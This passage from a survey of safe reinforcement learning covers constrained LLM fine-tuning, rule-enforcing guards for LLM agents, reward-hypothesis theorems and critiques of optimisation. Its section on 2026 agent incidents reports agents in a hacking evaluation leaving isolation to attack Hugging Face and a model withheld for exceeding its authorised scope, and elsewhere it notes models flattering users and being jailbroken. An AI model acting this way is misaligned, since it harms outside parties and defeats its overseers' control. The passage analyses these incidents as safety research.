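Further training for another task can also make a safe model less safe. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, address this by limiting how many safety examples may get worse. Their data contain 5,000 prompts with safe replies. For each prompt, they measure the loss Δ, the fall in the log probability that the model gives the safe reply. At most 5% of the examples may have a Δ above 0.1, which means the probability has fallen by about 10%.

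A count of violations jumps from one whole number to the next, so gradient-based training can't use it. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a continuous upper bound. With the settings in their main experiments, the bound reduces to requiring that the average of max(0, Δ) be at most 0.005. This is once more a limit on an average, but gains on some examples cannot offset losses on others. It also implies the limit they wanted, that at most 5% of the examples lose more than 0.1, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.005. The training then follows the barrier rule of the safety filters, applied to the model's parameters instead of a drone's position. In tests where half the new training data was harmful, they report better results than those of seven earlier defences. Their bound covers only the probability of 5,000 fixed texts, so the model may still write something harmful that is not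 among them.

Bounding harm as people judge it requires human ratings for the final calibration. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and draw several replies to each prompt. Their system keeps the replies whose machine-assigned harm score is below a cutoff and returns any one of them, or declines to answer if none are left. To set the cutoff, the system uses human ratings of the harm in replies to a sample of prompts. It picks the highest cutoff for which an upper confidence bound on a measure of the worst ratings, such as the average of the most harmful 5%, stays within the limit at that cutoff and every lower one.

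This guarantee holds however much the machine score disagrees with people. A bad score only causes a lower cutoff and more refusals. The main theorem holds approximately for large samples, and only for prompts from the same population as the rated ones. Raters can also miss harm, such as medical advice that sounds sensible but is wrong.

Two other methods intervene while the model generates text. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) adapts the idea of Sootla and colleagues by adding the remaining cost budget to the state. Its proofs concern constraints that hold with probability 1. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost during generation, so the model needs no further training.

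| Method | What the method limits | Source of the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost score, without a guarantee | Learned cost model |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Average cost score, if the penalty is large enough | Learned classifier |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost score, with a stated confidence | Learned cost model |
| RAD | Cost scores relative to a reference model | Learned cost model |
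| Entesari and Fazlyab | Share of safety examples that get worse | Probabilities of fixed safe replies |
| Chen and colleagues | Tail of the harm ratings, with a stated confidence | Human raters |

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of agents that plan with learned models of their surroundings, draws a similar distinction. A plan that satisfies the cost condition within the model may still have a higher cost in reality, and the condition may leave out a relevant harm.

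### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent also acts, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. Ordinary software can check these actions before they take effect, much as a shield checks a drone's commands. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language in which users write such checks as rules. Each rule has a trigger (such as an attempt to run code), a condition to test, and a response (such as blocking the action). The checks take milliseconds.

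A language model can also write the rules. When OpenAI's o1 wrote them for agents that control robots, 95.56% of the actions the rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of all dangerous actions. Rules from the same model identified 87.26% of risky code and kept self-driving cars from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios. Software that enforced the robot rules perfectly would still let through nearly three in ten dangerous actions, because no rule covers them.

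*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) deals with rules about the order of actions. For example, a customer-service agent might have to verify a caller's identity before it opens an account. Developers write the rules in a special language, or a language model derives them from a written policy. The system, Agent-C, translates the rules into logic and, like a preemptive shield, enforces them while the model generates its next action.

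The paper reports that agents followed the rules in 100% of cases and caused no harm on its benchmarks. Their task success matched or exceeded that of agents under existing safeguards. Full compliance is expected of a system that excludes violations by construction, so the task success result is more informative. It suggests that strict rules need not make an agent less useful, at least on tasks where the developers know which rules matter.

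Rules about past actions are easier to enforce than the rule for the water tank, because the software needs only a record of what the agent has done and no model of what might happen next. Some rules for software agents do require predictions. For example, if an agent must complete every payment within an hour of starting it, a log of past actions cannot show whether the bank's system will still be running when the agent needs to finish the payment.

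### Cooling plants and robots

DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies tested reinforcement learning on the cooling systems of two real facilities. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the first site was a university's chiller plant and the second a mixed-use commercial building.

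The agent recommended setpoints, the target values that the existing controllers then tried to reach. It considered only actions that passed the safety constraints, usually choosing the one with the lowest predicted energy use and occasionally exploring another. If no action was safe, the building's existing control rules took over. This design is closer to a shield with a backup controller than to a Lagrange multiplier, because the system discarded unsafe actions however much energy they would have saved.

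These trials used real equipment, so they avoid the main weakness of the simulation experiments. But energy savings measure performance, not safety, and the 2022 paper lists constraint satisfaction among the challenges. The 2026 survey describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Such a design is also easier to test safely in a cooling plant than on a drone, because a building warms up slowly, which leaves time to hand control back, while a drone two metres from a wall may have no safe action left.

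Little has been published on safety filters in regular use on robots and aircraft. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, illustrates constrained learning with Safety Gym and with SafeVLA, which applies CMDPs to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It also describes Sirius, a system in which a human operator takes over in difficult situations and the robot learns from these interventions. Sirius offers no formal safety guarantees. Judging a filter in daily use would require accident rates with and without it for the same kind of work.

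### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI described the events in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack.

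In this incident, the external barriers around the evaluation should have kept the agents inside it, and the agents' training should have kept them from attacking an outside company even when they could. The second requirement is demanding in a test of hacking skills, where the same action is allowed against one target and forbidden against another.

In a later case, Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reports that OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This suggests that training had not given the model a dependable limit, but it does not show whether a barrier outside the model would have kept it within that scope.

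Both cases show that such failures occur in advanced systems as well as in grid worlds, but not how often. We cannot infer from the 700 agents out of 1,200 that a single agent has a 58% chance of joining an attack, because the agents exchanged messages and influenced one another. The attack is closer to one event than to 1,200 independent trials, and calculating a rate would also require knowing in how many similar evaluations nothing went wrong. Finding the cause would require comparing agents that differ only in the limit or barrier in question. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether a separate cost limit or a computed shield would have prevented the attack.

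## What a maximised reward can express

Proofs and experiments about how well an algorithm pursues a reward or keeps to a limit don't settle whether a designer can write every goal as a reward. In 2004 Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what conditions a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

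### Five axioms

Their starting point is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
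- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each outcome has a utility u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

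For an agent that acts over time, an outcome is a whole history of observations and actions. The four axioms already allow a reward for each step. If h is the history so far and h·t is the same history with one more step t, the designer can set the reward for that step to u(h·t) − u(h), and these rewards add up to the utility of the complete history. But each reward may depend on everything since the start of the run, whereas the reward functions in ordinary reinforcement learning are Markov, which means that they depend only on the current state and action.

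Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The factor may differ from step to step, but it has to be the same for every pair of histories. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount can vary between steps. The hypothesis therefore holds for exactly the preferences that satisfy the five axioms.

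Each axiom has critics. The philosopher Ruth Chang, for example, argues that people cannot always compare virtues such as justice and mercy, which would violate completeness. Continuity and independence cause the most trouble for safety.

### A prohibition has no break-even point

Suppose the drone's operator ranks a fast delivery (A) above a slow one (B), and a slow one above hitting a pedestrian (C). The operator also holds that any chance of hitting a pedestrian is worse than none. Continuity requires a lottery between A and C that is exactly as good as B. If the chance of C is zero, the lottery is just A, which is better than B. If the chance is above zero, even one in a billion, the lottery is worse than B. No lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B, so the axiom fails. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) give the general form of this argument in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*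 and call the operator's principle "Safety First".

A large penalty does not reproduce the prohibition. With utilities of 10 for A, 6 for B and −1,000,000 for C, the operator would still risk C to get A instead of B if the chance of C were below about 1 in 250,000. A penalty a thousand times larger lowers that threshold to 1 in 250 million. Setting the utility of C to minus infinity removes the threshold, but then a one-in-a-billion risk of C scores the same as certain disaster, so the agent has no reason to reduce a risk it cannot eliminate.

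In a known environment, a finite penalty can still produce the right choice. The drone's long route has a reward of 6 and a collision probability of 0.01, so any penalty above 600 per collision keeps the drone at the depot, where it earns no reward and has no risk of collision. But if a new route opens with the same reward and a collision probability of 0.001, a penalty of 601 no longer keeps the drone at the depot, so the designer has to know the smallest risk of any available route before choosing the penalty.

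A limit on expected cost also violates continuity. If the limit is a collision probability of 0.04, the operator's favourite policy takes the short route on one flight in three, which puts it exactly at the limit. Taking the short route any more often makes the policy unacceptable, and therefore worse than always taking the long route, so again there is no break-even point.

The same limit makes the operator's ranking violate independence. The operator ranks the long route above the short one because the short one exceeds the limit. Under independence, that order should hold when one part of each route is mixed with two parts of the long route. But the mix of short and long flights is within the limit and returns 7.33, while the long route alone returns 6, so the operator prefers the mix. Csaba Szepesvári had contrasted constrained MDPs with the reward hypothesis in a blog post, *Constrained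 MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

Bowling and colleagues add that constrained MDPs break a weaker principle that they find much harder to give up, which is that the best way to continue a run should not depend on what might have happened in it but did not. In the coin-toss MDP that Heck and colleagues' theorem relied on, whether a gamble on the left is acceptable can depend on what the agent would have done on the right. Although this dependence looks irrational once the coin has landed, an operator who wants to bound the risk of a whole mission before take-off has good reason to accept it, because the bound applies to all the branches together.

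### Tasks beyond a single reward

Whether a reward can express a task depends on what counts as a task. If the task is to follow one particular deterministic policy, a reward can always express it, because the designer can assign a reward of 1 to the action the policy prescribes and 0 to any other. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers richer tasks, in which the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of runs. For each type, it proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

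A drone that makes one round trip a day illustrates the proof. The operator wants it to fly out by the east corridor and back by the west, or the other way round, so that neither neighbourhood gets all the noise. The state records only whether the drone is on its way out or back. A policy's return V is then the sum of one term for each leg, and whatever the rewards are,

$$V(\text{EW})+V(\text{WE})=V(\text{EE})+V(\text{WW}).$$

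If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward function can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. A linear programme finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

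The proof assumes that the state does not record which corridor the drone took on its way out. If the state does record this, the designer can reward the drone for returning by the other corridor. A reward with several components can also help. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that, for any set of deterministic policies, some such reward can characterise that set. For the drone, two cost limits of at most one flight a day through each corridor are enough. These limits fail if the drone may randomise, because tossing a coin to choose between two east flights and two west flights also averages one flight a day through each corridor.

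Enlarging the state does not solve one of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which the designer wants a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward collected during a run can depend on that action. The requirement is odd if the state really is unreachable. If a gust could carry the drone there, the probability of reaching it is no longer zero and the difficulty disappears.

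Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set the stricter standard that a reward must rank all policies correctly. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also order the imperfect ones. Their first theorem covers any rule that ranks policies by several returns at once. A single reward function on the same states can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does.

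The cost limit fails this test. If the drone takes the short route with probability p, its return under any reward function is a straight line in p, which rises, falls or stays level. The operator ranks policies higher as p increases to 1/3 and lower beyond that, so no reward function can reproduce this ranking. Leaving aside degenerate cases, Skalse and Abate proved similar results for maximising the worst of several returns, counting how many targets a policy reaches, and putting one reward strictly before another.

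Here a larger state can recover the best policy but not the whole ranking. Suppose the depot rolls a die before each flight and the state includes the result. A reward that heavily penalises the short route unless the die shows 1 or 2 makes the one-third mix the only best policy. But the designer must first solve the constrained problem to know which numbers to allow. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) similarly found that a wider class of problems, which includes constrained MDPs, cannot be formulated with a reward function that stays the same over time. The primal-dual loop avoids this limit by changing its reward, r − λc, whenever it updates λ.

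The second theorem of Skalse and Abate concerns risk aversion. Many people would prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such people as maximising a concave function of the total, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate proved that a designer cannot build this curve into a Markov reward when the discount factor is at least 0.5, because any two reward functions that rank all conceivable runs in the same order then have returns that differ only by a constant and a scale factor.

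The limit arises because a Markov reward cannot depend on how much the agent has already collected unless the state records it. If the state includes the running total, the designer can set each reward to f(new total) − f(old total), where f is the concave function, and (leaving discounting aside) the rewards add up to f of the final total. Sootla and colleagues used the same device when they added the remaining budget to the state.

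Adding up rewards within a run cannot express every kind of caution. The variance of the return and the average of its worst 5% both depend on the whole distribution of runs, so they cannot be calculated by summing rewards within a single run. Maximising a reward may still produce the right policy if the state includes more information. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Under a heavy penalty on variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if the state records the first number.

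The third theorem covers what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. For example, a drone may be required to always be able to return to the depot. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising every state from which return is impossible. But no single reward expresses it in all environments, unless the modal condition makes no real difference. Recording more of the past in the state does not help, because the drone's ability to return depends on the transition probabilities.

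Modal conditions matter for safety because they leave a margin for error. A drone that avoids states where a crash is likely is better protected against flaws in the simulator than one that only avoids crashing in simulation. Shields already enforce such conditions, but a designer who wants to enforce them through a reward has to do the shield's backward calculation first.

### The dispute over scalar reward

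In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the bolder proposal that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximise reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They first establish that Silver and colleagues mean a scalar reward, a single number at each step. Silver and colleagues wrote that such a number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and risk-averse or risk-seeking utilities. They preferred this general solution to methods with several objectives, which they regarded as solutions to special cases.

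Vamplew and colleagues dispute this preference. As Shakerinava and colleagues summarise their case, a scalar reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

The theorems support part of each position. A scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but according to Skalse and Abate it can't combine objectives on the same states in any other way. It can represent different trade-offs over time if the discount may vary, and risk-averse utilities only if the state records enough of the past. Silver and colleagues' list omits cost limits and strict priorities, which are what a safety engineer is most likely to want. The argument from generality also seems to favour using several rewards, since a method for several rewards includes the single reward as its simplest case.

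The two papers are partly about different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what is enough to produce intelligence. Their hypothesis could be true even if a scalar reward is a poor way to specify safe behaviour, because an agent could become very capable by maximising a number that leaves out much of what people care about.

### Ranking safety first

If absolute prohibitions violate the continuity axiom, one response is to drop it. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that, under the other three axioms, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of a single one. The person compares two lotteries by the expected value of the first entry and looks at the second only if the first is tied. This is called a lexicographic order, and it resembles the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second.

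Shakerinava and colleagues proved that with one kind of disaster, the Safety First principle, and continuity among the safe outcomes, the list has two entries. If P(π) is the probability that policy π avoids disaster and U(π) is its expected utility when it does, π is better than π′ exactly when

$$P(\pi)>P(\pi')\quad\text{or}\quad\big[\,P(\pi)=P(\pi')\ \text{and}\ U(\pi)>U(\pi')\,\big].$$

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) introduced algorithms that maximise one reward and then, among the policies that do so, maximise a second. They proved that these algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies and used them to impose safety constraints.

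Shakerinava and colleagues proved that a lexicographic problem in a finite environment always has a policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state. Under a cost limit, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. They trace the difference to independence, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and cost limits do not. However, the proof assumes that both entries are discounted, so that later harm counts for less. It does not cover the plain probability of ever meeting disaster, which is not discounted.

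The main difficulty is that exact ties almost never occur by chance. Suppose one route has a reward of 6 and a collision probability of 0.010000, and another has a reward of 1,000 and a collision probability of 0.010001. A strict ranking picks the first. If the drone may also stay at the depot, the ranking keeps it there, as an absolute shield does. Estimation makes this worse. If two routes both have a true collision probability of 0.01 and each has 10,000 recorded flights, their observed collision rates will be exactly equal only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, sampling error determines which route the drone takes, and the reward has no influence.

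The remedy is a tolerance. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 method by Wray and colleagues that allows each objective some slack. But tolerances bring problems of their own. Consider three routes:

| Route | Collision probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 8 |

Suppose the operator ignores differences in risk of up to 0.015. The operator then prefers route 2 to route 1 and route 3 to route 2 because of their higher reward, but prefers route 1 to route 3 because it is safer. These preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity.

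Measuring the tolerance from the safest available option removes the circle, but adding an option the drone never uses can then change its choice among the others. With only these three routes, the drone's risk must be within 0.015 of route 1's, and it takes route 2. If it may also stay at the depot, which has no risk, route 1 is the only route still within the tolerance, so the drone switches to route 1.

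A fixed threshold avoids both problems. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes this approach, in which every policy that meets the threshold counts as equally safe. But a threshold on the collision probability is the same as the cost limit, so it again implies how much reward a collision is worth.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that such cases may be less common in practice. An operator who flies drones over a city, for example, has already accepted some risk to pedestrians. Strict priority makes more sense for rules about the agent's own actions, if the software can determine with certainty which actions comply. A customer-service agent can always verify a caller's identity before opening an account, so many policies tie at zero violations and the second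 reward can be used to choose among them. Strict priority is harder to justify when the agent has to estimate risk from a fixed log, as in *LexiSafe* (2026), because every estimate contains sampling error.

### Still a form of optimisation

The theorems show that there are goals no single fixed Markov reward can express. They do not refute the optimisation frame, because an agent with a cost limit or a strict priority still looks for the best policy under some ordering. Shakerinava and colleagues say their results preserve utility maximisation. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards, constraints and lexicographic rankings as different languages for describing goals, and list the last two as more expressive than a Markov reward. They suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience describes some kind of preference ordering.

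The theorems don't give the frame much support either. Any deterministic policy is optimal under some reward function, so an observer can describe even a drone that follows a flight manual line by line as maximising something. But we can't learn from that description how the drone selects its actions. Sarma objects to an agent that weighs a boundary against other gains when it decides, and a theorem about which orderings a reward can represent does not address that objection.

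## Arguments that optimisation is the wrong frame

Sarma's objection concerns how a system decides, so correct behaviour alone would not answer it. She points out that a courtroom recording and a witness can both produce the statement that the defendant was at the scene, but only the witness is obliged to tell the truth. Other critics ask who chose the problem an agent solves, or doubt that safety is a property of a single agent.

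### Boundaries without a price

In a single-author preprint from February 2026, Sarma separates rules from norms. A rule forbids something specific, such as printing a certain word. A norm is a standard that also applies in situations nobody has foreseen, such as the standard that one should not assert something without sufficient evidence. Her argument that norms cannot govern an optimiser has four steps:

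1. A system that norms govern treats some violations as impermissible, however much it would gain from them. Sarma calls this incommensurability.
2. Such a system can also stop when a violation threatens, even if continuing has the highest expected value. She calls this apophatic responsiveness.
3. In an optimiser, the maximisation of an objective determines every change of internal state and every output. All values therefore end up on one scale, and the system always produces whatever scores highest.
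4. An optimiser therefore meets neither condition.

For example, if a chatbot scores 100 points for accuracy, it will give up accuracy whenever flattering the user scores 101. The argument covers only systems that consist purely of optimisation. An executive who maximises earnings can still refuse to cross a moral line. Sarma thinks an executive who crosses it has failed to use an ability that an optimiser lacks.

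She sets two functional criteria for the mechanism that stops the system. Detecting a boundary must trigger it, rather than comparing expected rewards, and it must interrupt the process directly instead of adjusting its parameters. Suppose two of the delivery drone's position sensors disagree by ten metres. An optimiser could average the readings and carry on, while her mechanism would suspend the flight.

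Sarma also argues that this mechanism cannot work by inference. If the drone's software is faulty, a monitor that relies on the same software may misjudge the fault. A second monitor could check the first, but it would need a third, and so on without end. She concludes that detection has to be a direct reflex, like pulling a hand off a hot stove. In engineering terms, she compares it to a watchdog timer, a circuit that resets a computer when the software stops responding.

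The regress is a good reason to keep a monitor separate from whatever it monitors, but a reflex can fail too. A reflex also fits poorly with her account of norms. A watchdog timer only has to detect a missing signal, whereas recognising that a statement lacks sufficient evidence, in a situation nobody foresaw, seems to require judgement, which the regress argument rules out.

### Whether a trained network maximises anything

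Sarma's argument is mainly about language models trained with RLHF. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise a reward. But when the trained model writes a reply, the software only samples tokens from the model's probabilities, without calculating a reward. Even software that always picked the most likely token would maximise only the probability of the next token.

Sarma still counts this as optimisation, because training shaped the probabilities to earn reward. She reasons differently about people. Evolution selected human brains for reproductive success, but in her view it produced mechanisms that follow their own internal logic and do not track fitness in real time. One could say the same of a trained network. The mathematics of training would then not settle whether a particular network has acquired something that works like a boundary.

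Her premise is more accurate for some other systems. An agent that estimates the return of every action and takes the one with the highest estimate maximises at each step. So does software that samples many replies from a language model and outputs the one with the highest reward.

Sarma also cites the fact that language models tend to agree with users' mistakes, invent facts, and give reasons that played no part in their answers. Her theory predicts all of these failures, but more ordinary explanations, such as gaps in the training data, predict them too, and people fail in the same ways. Sarma allows that a person who fails like this may still have the ability to stop. By the same reasoning, a language model's failures cannot prove that it lacks the ability. The failures are a good reason not to rely on that ability, especially since clever prompts can get a model to comply with requests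 it was trained to refuse.

### Filters, rankings and separate modules

An obvious response to Sarma is to rank the safety objective strictly above all others. She answers that the point at which an agent stops improving the first objective and turns to the second shows when it becomes willing to trade off the first. This is true of rankings with a tolerance. Under a strict ranking, the agent never accepts a loss in the first objective for any gain in the second. Strict rankings are hard to use with estimated risks, but this practical difficulty doesn't support her claim that they contain a hidden trade-off.

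Another response is to add a safety filter, which Sarma calls external management. In her view, the need for a filter confirms that the optimiser cannot govern itself, and a filter blocks only what is on its list, while a norm also covers unlisted cases.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose GRACE, a design more flexible than a list. They share Sarma's suspicion of systems in which a single policy weighs usefulness and ethics together, because outsiders then can't see why the system made a decision, contest it or verify that it is safe. GRACE has three modules. A moral module uses explicit logic to work out which types of action are permissible. A decision module, which can be almost any agent, picks the most useful action of a permitted type. A guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it does not comply.

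The moral module uses reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, and ranks some above others. In the paper's main example, an AI therapist has a reason to protect private data. When a patient writes that they are going to a park and will hurt themselves, the system does nothing because the patient's location is private. A human adviser then tells the module that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds this reason and ranks it above privacy.

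The example raises two problems for Sarma. First, stopping was the wrong thing to do, so a mechanism that halts whenever a boundary is threatened is not safe in every situation, just as it would be unsafe for a drone to suspend all processing in mid-air. Second, a boundary can yield without being traded against reward. A reason that the module ranks higher can override privacy, but no gain in the therapist's effectiveness can. Sarma contrasts boundaries that never yield with weights that yield to enough reward, and privacy in this example fits neither description.

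GRACE can still leave a moral conflict to the optimiser. If the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene, the moral reasoning module has no ranking between respecting that wish and reporting the risk, so it permits both and the decision module chooses. That module may estimate how serious the danger is, but it may also consider its own objective. Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with scenarios and mention two proof-of-concept implementations, but have not yet measured how reliably it works or how much it reduces usefulness.

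Sarma's answer to GRACE is that it confirms her thesis. Its designers had to separate the moral reasoning from the optimiser, she argues, because an optimiser cannot do such reasoning, and controlling an instrument from outside does not turn it into an agent. Her two criteria for the stopping mechanism allow a more exact comparison:

| Mechanism | What triggers it | What it does | Meets both criteria? |
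|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing separate from the reward | Lowers the score of harmful actions | No |
| Lagrange multiplier | Average cost above the limit | Raises the penalty used in training | No |
| Shield | A proposed action outside the safe set | Blocks or replaces the action | Yes |
| GRACE's guard | A proposed action of no permitted type | Blocks the action and may request another | Yes |

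Jahn and colleagues note that in some applications their guard may amount to a shield. Both mechanisms fall short of Sarma's specification only because they are outside the agent, whereas she wants the mechanism built into it. But where the agent ends depends partly on how it is described. The shield is outside the agent if "the agent" means the learner, but part of it if the term covers the whole drone. Sarma leaves open whether a non-optimising component in a hybrid system could qualify, and calls this an empirical question about specific designs. Her argument therefore does not rule out a shielded system, even if it succeeds against a pure optimiser.

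Whether the mechanism belongs to the agent matters more for responsibility than for safety. A pedestrian is equally safe whether the drone stops because of its own norms or a shield. Sarma's main concern is accountability, and she concludes that designers, deployers and operators bear all the responsibility. Her point about lists does bear on safety, because a shield against collisions will not stop the drone from waking patients in the hospital ward.

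### Who decides what counts as harm

Someone has to write the rule that a shield enforces, and Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that this work is political and that no formal method can do it. Their argument is about AI systems in general, but it applies directly to constrained MDPs (CMDPs). Before a CMDP can be solved, someone must decide what the state records, what earns reward, which harms count as costs and how much of each to allow. The people affected may disagree about these decisions, and more data may not settle the disagreement. The algorithm that solves the CMDP takes the decisions as given, so its guarantee holds for a problem that some people chose on behalf of others.

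Dobbe and colleagues distinguish normative uncertainty, where there is an answer to find out, from normative indeterminacy, where no agreed standard exists yet. The operator may not know whether flights disturb the hospital ward, but can find out from the patients. If some residents care most about fast deliveries of medicine and others about quiet streets, a survey can show how many people hold each view but not which view is right.

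Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par if they are comparable in importance but neither is better and they are not equal. A single reward function cannot represent this. Suppose a resident considers fast deliveries and quiet streets to be on a par. Since neither is better, the reward function would have to give them the same number. Slightly faster deliveries would then get a higher number than quiet streets, even if the resident still thinks that neither is better. Chang discusses one person's choices, but they extend the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power.

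Chang has proposed that a machine should stop at a hard choice and wait for human input. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) criticises her for not saying which kind of AI she means and for assuming that machines should recognise hard choices as people do. An agent with only a single score could not follow her proposal, because hard choices and choices that hardly matter would both appear as ties or small differences in that score.

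Vague concepts make agreement harder. For example, people may disagree about how close the drone may fly to a bedroom window before the flight counts as an intrusion. Dobbe and colleagues discuss three responses and find each incomplete. Some people believe there is an exact answer, which designers could find by learning people's preferences from their behaviour, but behaviour can be hard to observe without surveillance. Others believe that no scheme can capture everything people value, and defend the right to refuse the system, but refusal alone may not lead to anything better. A third group believes that "intrusion" means whatever a community agrees it means, which favours a common standard such as ten metres, but this leaves the disagreement to whoever has to apply the standard.

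They describe four stages at which such choices come up, each with its own dilemma. The drone examples in this table show what they might involve:

| Stage | Dilemma | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the problem | Including everyone affected, or reaching a decision | Do people under the route have a say, or only the customers? |
| Choosing what to model | Leaving out something important, or recording something that should stay out | Should the drone's camera check whether the ward is occupied? |
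| Optimising | Meeting the specification, or working well in its setting | Is the drone acceptable if it rarely crashes but frightens children? |
| Putting the system into use | Letting people leave, or letting them change it | Can a resident ban flights over her garden, or only complain? |

Dobbe and colleagues want people to be able to dissent at every stage, by giving feedback that challenges the basis of the specification. A resident who says that no drones should fly over the neighbourhood objects to the flights themselves, and converting her objection into a penalty per flight already rejects part of it. If people cannot agree, developers should keep the option of not building the system.

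Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, goes further and rejects the assumption that designers can encode an underlying definition of the good in their tools, partly because new technology changes the activities it enters. The concept of a jaywalker, for example, appeared only after cars changed what streets were for. Similarly, if people are surveyed about their preferences on drones before any drones fly, the results may be out of date once they do.

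The best reply is that a company has to operate its drones somehow, and any way of doing so settles these questions, openly or not. A dispatcher who always picks the long route over both the short route and the depot behaves as if a collision carried a penalty of between 44.4 and 600 units of reward, even if she would never assign it a number. A written collision limit of 0.04 at least gives residents a number to challenge. This reply is strong for harms that the model includes but weaker for those it leaves out, such as noise or fear, because a published collision limit can make a system look accountable while the choice to omit other harms stays hidden.

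Documentation can expose some of these omissions. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) that the distinctive risks of reinforcement learning come from how the task is initially specified, so checking the outputs afterwards is not enough. For instance, a video service can maximise the time people spend on it without giving them anything they value. Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers publish a reward report recording the feedback and metrics they considered, why they chose the states, actions and rewards, and when they will revise these choices. Auditors could then examine the design, and opponents could challenge it in court.

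A reward report has to be kept up to date because a system can change its surroundings. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Los Gatos, California, where navigation software congested suburban roads by sending drivers down a short cut. Each driver followed a route that the software predicted would be quick, and the residents were not its users. For the delivery drone, a report might state who chose the limit of 0.04, why noise is not a cost, and how many complaints would reopen the question. The paper includes sample reports for a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control, but no evidence that such reports lead companies to change their designs. Reward reports also leave the optimisation in place, since their purpose is to make designers justify what they optimise.

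### Preferences and standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that satisfying preferences would be the wrong target even if everyone agreed on whose preferences count. It proposes that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. For example, customers may want a delivery drone to cut across a school playground at lunchtime, but that does not make it acceptable conduct for a delivery service.

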